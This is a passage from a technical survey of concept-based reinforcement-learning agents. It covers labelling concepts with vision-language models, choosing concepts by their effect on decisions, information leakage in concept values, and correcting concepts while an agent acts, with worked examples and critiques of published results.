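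Picture size can also affect how well an annotator reads a frame. Claude 4 Sonnet's average score was only about 0.3 at the games' original resolution of 160 × 210 pixels, but 0.68 when Baghel and Chopra enlarged the frames to 1280 × 720.

Baghel and Chopra also had the models play the games and found that a bad list of objects can make them play worse. In Space Invaders, GPT-4o scored 130 points from the picture alone, 185 with a correct list added, and 65 with a list it had made itself. They ran each condition only twice, and the players were language models, not reinforcement-learning agents. But a bad list would affect an agent with a strict concept bottleneck more, since that agent chooses its actions without seeing the picture.

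*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo et al., 2026) tested later models on multiple-choice questions about frames from ten Atari games. Twenty questions were about which objects were in a frame and where, and twenty were about how things were moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the object questions correctly but only 60–69% of the motion questions, depending on how much reasoning it did. GPT-5.4 scored 91% on objects and 73–74% on motion. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on objects (61–65%) than on motion (65–72%). The test is small, the models are no longer the newest, and choosing among a few answers is easier than giving coordinates. The results suggest that at least some models now label positions much better than GPT-4o did. Neither study trained a concept-based agent on the newer labels, so the effect on reward is unknown.

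A designer can avoid the weakness with motion by asking only for positions and subtracting successive positions to get speeds. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this in a system called iTRACE, which also avoids querying a model about every frame. GPT-4o first proposes a list of useful features. For the game Skiing, these include the positions of the next gate, the nearest tree and the skier, and the skier's horizontal speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a program to extract the features from an image that another model has divided into regions. Because a single program might be faulty, the researchers requested 50 and chose one from the largest group with identical outputs.

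The program was too slow to run during training, so the researchers used it to label 10,000 frames and trained a small network on them. The network was about 20,000 times faster. In a grid world where the agent looks for a red ball, the network matched the program on at least 97% of test frames for each yes-or-no feature. These figures measure agreement with the program rather than accuracy. If the program mistakes a tree for the skier, a network that copies it perfectly will make the same mistake.

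A language model can also write the definition of a concept instead of labelling examples. Shindo and colleagues tested this with GRAIL, the system that learns what "left of" means in each game. In the simplified version of Kangaroo, agents that used definitions from GPT-4o and Claude unchanged scored 1,112 and 910, compared with 3,683 for agents with definitions written by an expert. When the agents could adjust the language models' definitions during training, the scores rose to 3,540 and 3,625. Seaquest showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and Skiing showed little difference.

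Letting reward adjust a concept's definition can also distort it. In some Kangaroo runs, the learned concept "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. Shindo and colleagues report that such distortions typically appear when the penalty for departing from the original definition is too weak.

Some methods tolerate poor labels because their policies do not take concepts as input. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained robot policies to reconstruct visual concepts supplied by a vision-language model and gave them a bonus linked to how accurately they did so. The bonus encourages the robot to explore around relevant objects. With this method, a real robot arm succeeded at a manipulation task 80% of the time. Keeping concepts out of the policy's input means that a wrong one does less harm, but also that a person cannot steer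 the robot by overwriting one.

Outside reinforcement learning, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that labels from vision-language models were not yet accurate enough to replace those from expert annotators. On some datasets, poor labels also led to concept values that carried more information than the concepts' names suggest.

### Choosing concepts by their effect on decisions

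Good labels help little if the concept is irrelevant to the task. The Pong agent in LICORICE had to predict the "jerk" of its paddle, which is how quickly the paddle's acceleration changes, though it is unclear whether this concept is useful. However, leaving out an important concept can make the task impossible. LICORICE takes the list of concepts as given and describes choosing it as a separate problem.

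Raman and colleagues address that problem with a method called Decision-Relevant Selection. The designer starts with a bank of $K$ yes-or-no concepts, and the method picks at most $k$ of them. A small $k$ keeps the agent easy to follow. Testing every combination is infeasible because each would require training a new agent, and their version of DoorKey has about 7.7 billion ways to choose 11 concepts from a bank of 44.

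The method rests on the idea that two states may share the same concept values only if each action is about equally good in both. An agent that sees only the concepts can't tell such states apart, so it has to treat them alike. Raman and colleagues measure the difference between two states with the *Q-distance*, the largest gap between their action values for any one action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_{a} \big|Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s',a)\big|$$

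The *abstraction error*, $\epsilon$, of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that have the same concept values:

$$\epsilon = \max_{s,s' :\, g(s)=g(s')} D_{s,s'}$$

An earlier theorem on grouping states then limits how much value the agent can lose by using only these concepts. From any starting state, if the agent acts as well as the concepts allow, the loss is at most

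$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

### A loop of four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states arranged in a loop, so that moving right from state 4 leads to state 1. The agent can move left, stay or move right. It earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3 and nothing for a step it begins in state 2 or 4. The best policy is to stay in states 1 and 3 and to move from states 2 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in a rewarding state forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and starting one step away is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The mean over the four starting states is 9.5. The action values are:

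| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the agent may use only one concept. The concept "the state's number is even" groups state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. The two states in each group have the same action values, so $\epsilon = 0$, and the agent can follow the best policy and earn the full 9.5.

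The concept "the state's number is divisible by 3" separates state 3 from states 1, 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so $\epsilon = 1.9$. The agent must choose the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. If it always stays, it gets no reward when it starts in state 2 or 4. It does best by moving in one direction until it reaches state 3 and then staying there. Moving right, it gets 9.1 from state 1, 9 from state 2, 10 from state 3 and 8.19 from state 4, a mean of about 9.07.

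The method correctly ranks the first concept higher. But the bound for the second is $2 \times 1.9 / 0.1^2 = 380$, while the largest actual loss is 0.9, from state 1. No policy in this loop could lose more than 10, because 10 is the highest value available. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.05. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the multiplier on $\epsilon$ rises from 200 to 20,000. The abstraction error is therefore a reasonable way to rank sets of concepts, but a designer can rarely use the bound to predict how well an agent will perform.

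### The selection program

To choose the concepts, Raman and colleagues set up an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the variables take whole-number values. The variable $x_j$ is 1 if the method selects concept $j$, and $Y_{s,s'}$ is 1 if the selected concepts separate states $s$ and $s'$. In its main part, the program minimises the total Q-distance between states that the concepts fail to separate:

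$$\min_{x,Y} \sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_j \le k, \qquad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_{j} x_j\, \mathbf{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')]$$

The first constraint limits the number of concepts. The second counts a pair as separated only if at least one selected concept has different values in the two states. In the loop, "divisible by 3" fails to separate state 1 from states 2 and 4, which incurs a penalty of 1.9 for each pair, while "even" incurs no penalty. Another constraint requires the concepts to separate at least a fraction $\rho$ of the pairs in which the reference policy takes different actions.

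The full program also requires the concepts to separate pairs in order of Q-distance, starting with the largest. Raman and colleagues prove that, with this rule and $\rho = 0$, the program finds the smallest abstraction error possible with $k$ concepts. The proof does not cover the version they tested, because they found the rule too strict, dropped it, and set $\rho$ to 0.75. Restoring the rule lowered performance in CartPole, a version of the pole-balancing task. This makes sense given how loose the bound is. The rule limits the single worst confusion between states, even if it is rare, whereas the simplified program reduces total confusion.

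The program chooses concepts using action values from a reference agent, an ordinary agent already trained on the task without concepts. These values can be approximate. If each is off by at most $\delta$, the chosen concepts' abstraction error is at most $4\delta$ above the minimum. In the DoorKey task, a reference agent trained for only 100,000 steps was good enough. The program also stays small because agents encounter few of the possible combinations of concept values. In 200,000 steps of Pong, the reference agent encountered 1,951 of the $2^{228}$ combinations that 228 yes-or-no concepts allow. Selection took under ten minutes in every task.

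### Mistakes by the concept predictor

So far we have assumed that the concepts have their true values, but a concept predictor that makes mistakes can confuse two states that the true concepts would separate. Suppose a predictor has accuracy $\delta_j$ on concept $j$, and its errors are independent. If the concept's true values in two states differ, the predicted values also differ when both predictions are right or both are wrong, which has probability $\delta_j^2 + (1-\delta_j)^2$. At 85% accuracy, this is about 0.75. If two selected concepts distinguish the same pair of states, each with 85% accuracy, the chance that the predicted values differ for at least one of them rises to about 0.93. A second version of the method, DRS-log, uses these probabilities in place of the yes-or-no rule and so favours some overlap between concepts.

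This works only if errors fall at random. Raman and colleagues also prove that no choice of concepts is safe if an adversary decides where the errors fall. The adversary finds the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips every selected concept whose value differs from the other state's. The two states then have identical concept values, so the abstraction error is as large as possible. Only one state's predictions have changed, so in a task with millions of states, each concept predictor could be more than 99.9% accurate and still allow this. In the loop, wrongly predicting "even" in state 1 makes it look like states 2 and 4, and the abstraction error rises from 0 to 1.9.

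The proof covers only the abstraction error, although Raman and colleagues take the result to mean that the agent will perform poorly. The "divisible by 3" concept has the largest abstraction error possible in the loop, yet an agent using it loses only 0.43 on average. How much a confusion hurts performance depends on how often the agent reaches the confused states and whether it can recover. The proof does show that average accuracy is an incomplete test of a concept predictor, because a few errors in some states can matter more than many errors in others.

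### Results in five tasks

Raman and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones: choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose values vary most, and choosing those that individually best account for differences in action values. Each method selected a quarter of the bank. In the table, "true concepts" means the agent received correct values, and "learned concepts" means a network predicted them from images. The learned predictors were at least 95% accurate, except on speeds in CartPole, where they were at least 85% accurate.

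| Task | Concepts in the bank | Reward with true concepts | Reward with learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 12 | 159% above the best simpler method | at least 58% above |
| DoorKey (MiniGrid) | 44 | 28% above | optimal |
| Boxing | not reported | 5% above | optimal |
| Glucose | not reported | 44% above | not tested |
| Pong | 228 | poor | optimal |

The percentages compare scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so they depend on where the scale starts. In CartPole, the best agents with three concepts scored 77 when their predictors were 95% accurate, while agents with two concepts never scored above 38.

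The method's choices in DoorKey are easy to understand. On average, it chose three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which two of the simpler methods left out. Turning and moving forward have quite different effects depending on that direction. The method also chose one of the two concepts for whether the door is open and none for the column of the door or key.

The Glucose task is a simulator of type 1 diabetes and involved no patients, although the paper bases its claim to have tested "real-world healthcare environments" on it. Every five simulated minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose using six numbers, including the current blood glucose, its recent trend, the carbohydrates eaten and the insulin still active in the body. The reward penalises blood glucose that is too high or too low. Each concept records whether one of the six numbers is above a threshold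 that the researchers set by hand, so a program can calculate it exactly. The task therefore tests the choice of concepts but not the harder problem of recognising them in messy medical data.

The size of the gain in Glucose is also uncertain. The researchers set the ends of the scale, −20 and 40, after seeing how the policies performed, and a different lower end would change the percentage. An appendix reports a gain of 131% with ten concepts, while the main results report 44% for what appears to be the same setting.

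Raman and colleagues also compared the method with human judgement, using the bird photographs from the original concept bottleneck work. Researchers usually use 112 of the dataset's 312 attributes. When set to select 112, the method chose the same ones, and with 80 its accuracy was within 0.6% of the human selection's. But choosing the attributes that vary most also reproduced the human list, so this test does not show that taking decisions into account improves the selection.

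In all these tests, people had already done much of the work of choosing concepts when they wrote the bank. The method can discard a useless concept, but it can't add a missing one or move a badly placed threshold.

In Pong, oddly, the agent did poorly with true concepts and very well with learned ones that were sometimes wrong. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts could make better use of uncertainty. The form of the concepts may also explain the result. The agent received the true concepts as yes-or-no values but the learned ones as the network's unrounded scores. A score for "the ball is above the paddle" may rise as the ball gets further above it, which would also give the agent a rough measure of distance that is not part of the concept's name.

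## When a concept's value carries more than its name says

The Pong agent's unrounded scores may have given it more information than a yes or no would. Researchers call it *leakage* when a concept's numerical value carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. Leakage can raise an agent's reward, but it makes edits unreliable, because a person who overwrites the value also erases information they didn't know was there.

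### A door score that also locates the key

Consider a variant of DoorKey in which the agent must carry the key to the goal. The door may be open or closed at the start, and the key is equally likely to be on the agent's left or right, whatever the state of the door. The agent has a strict bottleneck with a single concept, "door open", so no named concept tells it where the key is. Joint training on reward and labels could still produce this agent:

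| Door | Key | Score for "door open" | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | On the left | 0.9 | Turn left |
| Open | On the right | 0.6 | Turn right |
| Closed | On the left | 0.1 | Turn left |
| Closed | On the right | 0.4 | Turn right |

The concept scores are always correct when rounded to 0 or 1, but the action selector also uses their distance from 0.5. It turns left when the score is near 0 or 1 and right when it is near 0.5. Suppose an operator sees a score of 0.6 for an open door and sets it to 1.0. The new value is correct, but the agent now turns left, away from the key. If the operator does this whenever the door is open, the agent's first turn in those episodes will be correct only half the time instead of always.

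The concept loss does little to prevent this. For an open door, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 for the two key positions have log losses of 0.11 and 0.51, an average of 0.31. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would distinguish the positions just as well, with an average loss of 0.015. With $\lambda = 0.1$, encoding the key's position this way adds only 0.0015 to the total loss.

### Definitions and measures

The formal definitions use *mutual information*, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be a concept's true value, $\hat{C}$ its predicted value and $Y$ the correct output. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage in the concept values.

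In *task leakage*, the predicted value says more about the output than the true value does:

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

In the example, whether the door is open gives no information about which way to turn, so $I(C;Y) = 0$, but the score determines the turn, so $I(\hat{C};Y)$ is 1 bit.

In *inter-concept leakage*, the predicted value of one concept says more about another concept than its true value does:

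$$I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

If the designer added a second concept, "key on the left", the door score could still carry the same bit of information about the key. Correcting the key concept might then have no effect, because the action selector could still use the door score.

Information can also bypass the concepts through a residual channel. The door score may then represent exactly what its name describes, but the agent can ignore it.

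Subtracting $I(C;Y)$ from $I(\hat{C};Y)$ seems a natural way to measure task leakage, but the result can be misleading. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(\hat{C};Y) - I(C;Y) = I(\hat{C};Y \mid C) - I(C;Y \mid \hat{C})$$

The first term on the right is the information that leaked in, and the second is the information the predictor lost through its mistakes. A predictor that leaks a lot and makes many mistakes could therefore score zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the first term alone. They train one classifier to predict $Y$ from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Their estimate of the leakage is how much better the second classifier predicts $Y$. On artificial data, the estimate usually fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in, though it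 was sometimes negative, which the true leakage cannot be.

A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs of concept-based classifier, and one had a leakage score of almost zero because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### What the output is for an agent

In classification, $Y$ is the label, such as the species of a bird. An agent has no such label, so anyone applying these definitions to one has to choose what $Y$ stands for. One option is the best action in each state, which Raman and colleagues want a set of concepts to determine.

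The full set of action values is another, more demanding option. If the goal is straight ahead, the best action is to move forward whether the goal is two steps away or ten, but the action values differ. A door score that also encoded the distance to the goal would leak information about the action values but not about the best action. An agent that chooses by comparing action values may still learn to encode the distance, because it is trained to estimate those values accurately.

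With either choice, the amount of leakage depends on which states the agent visits, so an edit that leads the agent to new states can make an earlier leakage measurement out of date.

### Accurate concepts can still leak

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary training requires each value to predict its concept but does not require it to exclude other information. In principle, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

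Their experiments, all on image classifiers, support this. In one dataset, the task was to name an object's shape, and the object's horizontal position was relevant but not among the concepts. The concept bottleneck model predicted every concept with 100% accuracy, yet its internal values removed 28% of the uncertainty about horizontal position, beyond what the true concepts explained, compared with 35% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck model's values also carried some information about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

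The concept bottleneck model identified the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while two models that passed on only rounded concept predictions did so 24% of the time. The named concepts were not enough for the task, so the first model must have been using other information.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to measure leakage. The researchers train a simple classifier on the true concepts and count any accuracy a model achieves above that level as leakage. On pictures of clothing, the classifier reached 60% accuracy, partly because the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91%, but fell to about 60% when the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones.

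The same comparison is possible for agents. The Pong agent of Raman and colleagues did better with learned concepts than with true ones, as we would expect if the learned concepts leaked information. The LICORICE agents never clearly beat agents with true concepts, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because true concepts were already enough for a high reward in those tasks and leaked information could have added little.

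Leakage can also make a concept's score misleading. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes an image classifier that encoded a basketball team's name in the concept "young" because the name helped predict that the person was male.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tested the remedies almost entirely on image classifiers. The simplest remedy is to round every prediction to 0 or 1 before passing it to the action selector. Rounding would remove information about the key's position from the door score, since 0.9 and 0.6 would both become 1.

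*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to unrounded labels and notes that it occurs in both joint and sequential training. Grupen's sequential variant, which stops reward from shaping the concept predictor, therefore doesn't fully prevent leakage. The predictor may still be less certain about the door when the key is nearby, and the action selector can learn to use that difference in certainty.

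Rounding concepts to 0 or 1 doesn't remove all leakage either. Makonnen and colleagues note that earlier work found a weaker form even then, since a predictor's mistakes can carry information. If it wrongly predicts an open door only when the key is on the left, each such mistake reveals the key's position.

Long concept lists make leakage easier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, with unrounded scores, a classifier can usually still separate the classes using random, meaningless concepts if there are roughly as many of them as there are dimensions in the image's internal representation. With enough scores, the concept layer barely limits the information that reaches the classifier.

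How much rounding hurts performance depends on how much the concepts leave out. In the clothing task, the two models with 0/1 concepts scored 52% and 58%, compared with 91% for the ordinary bottleneck. Rounding could also remove uncertainty that an agent could use. A concept score of 0.6 may mean that the door is out of view, in which case the agent should go and look.

Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty, with weight $\gamma$, for any information in a value that its concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the internal value's target is 3 for yes and −3 for no, and the penalty is the squared distance from the target. This would pull the two scores for an open door together. In the shape task, the largest $\gamma$ eliminated the measured leakage about horizontal position, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. For birds, the smallest $\gamma$ did not lower accuracy, and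 the largest lowered it only from 77.6% to 73.5%. The researchers argue that lower accuracy is not a bad sign here, because the model relies less on hidden information. That is a fair point about interpretability, but for an agent the equivalent loss would be in reward.

Kalampalikis and colleagues used a diagram drawn by a person to limit which concepts can affect which answers. This eliminated measurable leakage in the clothing task, and accuracy was 57%. Adding a residual channel, which they switched off at random during training, raised accuracy to 92%. Such a diagram would be harder to draw for an agent, since almost any concept can affect whether the agent should move forward.

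### Separating the residual from the concepts

The tag-game study did not measure whether whitening kept the residual separate from the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) later tested this on image classifiers in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, comparing whitening with a penalty on correlation and a penalty on estimated mutual information. Whitening and the correlation penalty address only linear relationships, whereas mutual information is zero only if the concepts and the residual are independent.

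After training, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones or with those of a randomly chosen picture. A classifier that relies on its concepts should do badly with random ones. The first dataset has 100 classes in 20 groups, and its concepts identify only the group. The second is the set of bird photographs, whose concepts are enough to identify the species. The table shows accuracy for three of the four kinds of residual classifier and for a strict bottleneck.

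| Design | 100 classes: predicted | True | Random | Birds: predicted | True | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | 75% | 99% | 2% |
| Untreated residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 76% | 96% | 19% |

On the 100-class task, random concepts barely affected the classifiers with an untreated or whitened residual, so these classifiers must have relied mostly on the residual. True concepts improved both, and someone who tried only true concepts might have concluded that the classifiers relied on them. The same problem appears in the bird results, where whitening and the mutual-information penalty did equally well with true concepts, but with random ones accuracy was 60% with whitening and 19% with the penalty.

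The mutual-information penalty worked best overall, but it can force a model to rely on bad concepts. With noisier labels for the bird concepts, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 76% to 73%. Zabounidis and colleagues also cite work on reinforcement-learning agents in which a similar penalty, applied among the concepts, increased reward, so removing leakage doesn't always reduce performance. But decorrelation alone may not be enough to prevent leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that joint training caused significant leakage even when researchers explicitly decorrelated the concepts.

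### Grupen's replacement test

Grupen tested for leakage in reinforcement-learning agents trained on the apple-harvesting game Clean Up. At every step, the test replaced all of each agent's predicted concepts with the true values from the simulator. If the agents had relied heavily on hidden information in their concept values, the reward should have dropped sharply. Over 100 trajectories, with five random seeds, it fell only very slightly. Grupen concludes that some leakage may exist but that the agents reliably encode the true concepts.

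The test is good evidence that these agents could earn nearly their usual reward without hidden information, but weaker evidence that they had little of it. The four-state loop from Raman and colleagues shows why. Suppose the agent's only concept is "the state's number is divisible by 3", and its predictor outputs 1 in state 3, 0.3 in state 1 and 0.1 in states 2 and 4. Every score rounds to the correct answer, but the 0.3 also lets the agent recognise state 1 and stay there, so it earns the maximum average of 9.5. With true values, the agent sees 0 in states 1, 2 and 4. If it treats 0 like 0.1 and moves right, its average falls by only 4.5%, to 9.07, even though the original scores had leaked everything it needed to choose the best action.

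In Clean Up, the true values may also have helped the agents by correcting prediction errors and giving the positions of teammates who might have been out of view. That benefit could have offset part of the loss from erasing leaked information. But the drop may not have come from leakage at all, since the action selector had learned from predicted values and may have handled exact ones less well. Replacing the concept values with those from another moment in the game, as in the image experiments, would show how much the agents depend on them, but not whether they depend on the named concept or the leaked information. Rounding the predictions without correcting them would be a better test for leaked information, at least for yes-or-no concepts.

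### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concepts are incomplete, as they usually are in practice. A model without leakage can't perform well if the task requires information that is in the input but missing from the concepts. In the smaller tag games, a residual helped agents with incomplete concepts, which supports this argument.

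The proposal is to allow *benign leakage*, which has two conditions. The residual should contain all the useful information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept should be in the part of the representation that an intervention overwrites. The DoorKey agent would satisfy both if it stored the key's position in a separate, unnamed number. An operator could then correct the door score without erasing the key's position.

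To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises mistakes the model makes when all its concepts have their true values. The test used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A classifier with 500 unnamed values and the extra loss reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for one designed to avoid leakage. The two predicted concepts about equally well. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, so the leaky classifier seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

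This is a strong case for a residual when the concepts are incomplete, but it does not establish that edits will be safe. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first is as close to holding as one likes. This can happen because an edit changes the concept but not the residual. For example, a DoorKey agent's residual might signal that the door score is wrong, and the action selector might learn to reverse the score in response. If an operator corrects the score, the signal remains, and the agent reverses the correct value.

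Verghese and colleagues also tested classifiers on bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. A further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small. The average peak increase in the task loss was 0.0054 without the further loss and 0.0004 with it.

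Neither study tested agents. An operator who corrects an agent may fix one concept and leave another wrong, or fix a concept at one step but not the next, so most corrections would probably be partial.

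## Correcting concepts while the agent acts

In the bird experiments, each set of corrections affected one prediction. An agent predicts its concepts again at every step, so a correction directly affects only one action, and the operator may have to repeat the correction a moment later.

### The correction loop

At each time step $t$, the procedure has four parts:

1. The concept predictor computes $\hat{c}_t = g(s_t)$, and the operator reads the values.
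2. The operator overwrites some of them, which gives an edited list, $\tilde{c}_t$.
3. The action selector computes the action, $a_t = f(\tilde{c}_t)$.
4. The agent acts, the world changes, and the next observation starts the loop again.

The value an operator enters to correct a concept depends on the concept's form. In LICORICE, the action selector receives only the most probable option for each discrete concept, so a correction swaps one option for another. An unrounded score has no obvious value that means "true". For image classifiers, *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the score for a probability slightly below 1, since the score for exactly 1 would be infinite.

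In a concept bottleneck policy, the edit lasts for one step. If $g$ misreads the door in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next, which looks almost the same, so the operator has to repeat the edit. Memory doesn't help the tag-playing agents of Zabounidis and colleagues, because it comes before the concept layer and never receives the corrected value. By contrast, *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which each predicted set of concepts feeds into the next prediction, so one edit carries through the whole forecast.

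An operator can repeat an edit by writing the current true value at every step or by holding one value fixed for the whole episode. In DoorKey, these methods give different values once the agent opens the door. An operator can also deliberately set a false value to change what the agent does. For example, someone who wants the defenders in the tag game to guard the left side could tell them that the attackers are coming from the left, whether or not they are.

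The effect of an edit at one step may not predict its effect when it is repeated at every step. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested driving models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. When the researchers inserted reasoning that called for acceleration, one model planned a longer path, as expected. But when the simulated car followed the edited plans at every step, it drove slower than without the edit, at 6.35 metres per second instead of 6.45. The difference is small, and the researchers edited text rather than a concept.

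*RolloutFaith* (2026) found a similar gap with edits inside world models, which are networks that predict what a game will look like next. One type of edit improved the immediate prediction in CartPole by only 0.34 percentage points, but its average benefit over later steps was 3.24 points. In another game, the same type of edit was harmful.

### How misreadings add up over an episode

Suppose the agent makes a harmful misreading with probability $p$ at each step, and the operator corrects a share $q$ of these misreadings before they affect the action. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing $T$ steps without a harmful misreading is

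$$\big(1 - p(1-q)\big)^{T}$$

With $p$ = 5% and 50 steps, this gives:

| Share of misreadings corrected | Chance of 50 steps without a harmful misreading |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Half | 28% |
| Three quarters | 53% |
| 95% | 88% |

Guaranteeing correct concepts at one of the 50 steps would raise the chance of an episode with no concept errors from 7.7% to only 8.1%. To make such an episode likely, an operator therefore has to keep correcting the agent and catch most of its mistakes.

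The independence assumption often fails, because an agent that misreads one frame tends to misread the next. In the extreme case, the agent misreads every step in 5% of episodes and none in the others. The average error rate is still 5%, but 95% of episodes need no correction. Correcting a random half of the misreadings would do little for the remaining episodes, since each would still have about 25.

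Studies of language-model agents often use the same formula, but their results depart from it in both directions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, proposed that such agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as the task goes on, but differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same pattern.

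*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on chains of 20 linked subtasks. If success on each subtask were independent of the others, the model's expected success rate would have been about 35%. It achieved 72.7%, partly because the test graded the chains more leniently than the separate subtasks. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. One error may make the next more likely, although harder tasks could also explain part of that gap.

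The calculation also ignores whether the agent can recover from an error. Over 50 steps, an error rate of 5% produces 2.5 harmful misreadings on average. If each wastes two of DoorKey's 200 steps, the return falls by only about 0.02, but in Sokoban a single misreading could make the puzzle unsolvable. Many misreadings do no harm. The LICORICE agent, for example, earned close to the maximum reward in DoorKey despite its concept errors.

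### Restoring concepts corrupted with noise

Ye and colleagues tested corrections by adding errors, because their agents rarely needed help otherwise. In PixelCartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every concept. In three tasks with discrete concepts, they changed each value at random with a probability of 0.2. All twelve DoorKey concepts would then be right in only about 7% of steps.

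The researchers then set one concept at a time to its true value, measured how much reward this recovered, and ranked the concepts by that amount. Finally, they corrected the top-ranked concept, then the top two, and so on. The noise reduced the reward considerably, and the reward rose as they corrected more concepts.

Correcting every concept unsurprisingly worked, since the action selectors had already earned nearly the maximum reward with mostly accurate concepts. Partial corrections also helped, which is more informative because they can do harm in image classifiers. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts can even increase the error when the values carry extra information. But the noise in LICORICE's test was random and new to the action selector, so the selector could not have learned to compensate for it. A concept predictor's own errors are present while $f$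 trains, so $f$ may learn to compensate for them, and correcting only some of them could then be riskier.

The ranking gave the corrections a further advantage because it required measuring the reward with each concept corrected, which an operator facing a new situation could not do. In PixelCartPole, the ranking may also reflect the units of the concepts. Noise of 0.2 is small for the cart's position, which ranges from −2.4 to 2.4, but about as large as the largest possible pole angle, 0.2095.

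In the two DoorKey cases mentioned earlier, changing "door open" corrected the agent's next action, but Ye and colleagues do not follow the rest of the episode.

### Correcting half the concepts

Raman and colleagues tested whether corrections work better when the concepts are well chosen. In every task except CartPole, they weakened the agents by training the concept predictors for one pass through the data instead of 25 and training the policies for less time. They then made a random half of each agent's concepts perfectly accurate. Choosing at random is a fairer test than LICORICE's ranking because it doesn't require knowing in advance which corrections will help.

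After the corrections, agents with concepts from Decision-Relevant Selection outscored agents with concepts from any other method by 40% in CartPole, 87% in DoorKey, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. These figures compare corrected agents with each other, so they do not measure how much the corrections helped. Raman and colleagues also report that effect for CartPole, where the agent's reward rose by 7% with half its concepts corrected and by 30% with three quarters corrected. The persistence calculation also gives larger gains as the remaining errors become rare, and in CartPole one bad stretch can end the episode.

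Raman and colleagues conclude that well-chosen concepts make corrections more effective, but the CartPole figures are less clear. Before any correction, their agent led the best alternative by at least 58%. Corrections that improved their agent by 7% left it 40% ahead, so if the two experiments are comparable, the best alternative improved by at least 21%. With three quarters corrected, their agent improved by 30% and led by 73%, which implies that the best alternative improved by at least 19%. Their agent stayed ahead throughout but did not consistently gain more from the corrections.

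The paper also has a theorem about corrections. It says that a set of concepts with a smaller abstraction error gives at least as much expected value at every level of correction. The proof uses two assumptions:

- When all concept values are correct, a smaller abstraction error gives at least as much expected value.
- If one set does at least as well as another at some level of accuracy, it also does at least as well at any lower level.

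The first assumption is the theorem's conclusion for full correction, and the second extends it to partial correction. The proof therefore adds little to the assumptions, and the main question is whether they hold.

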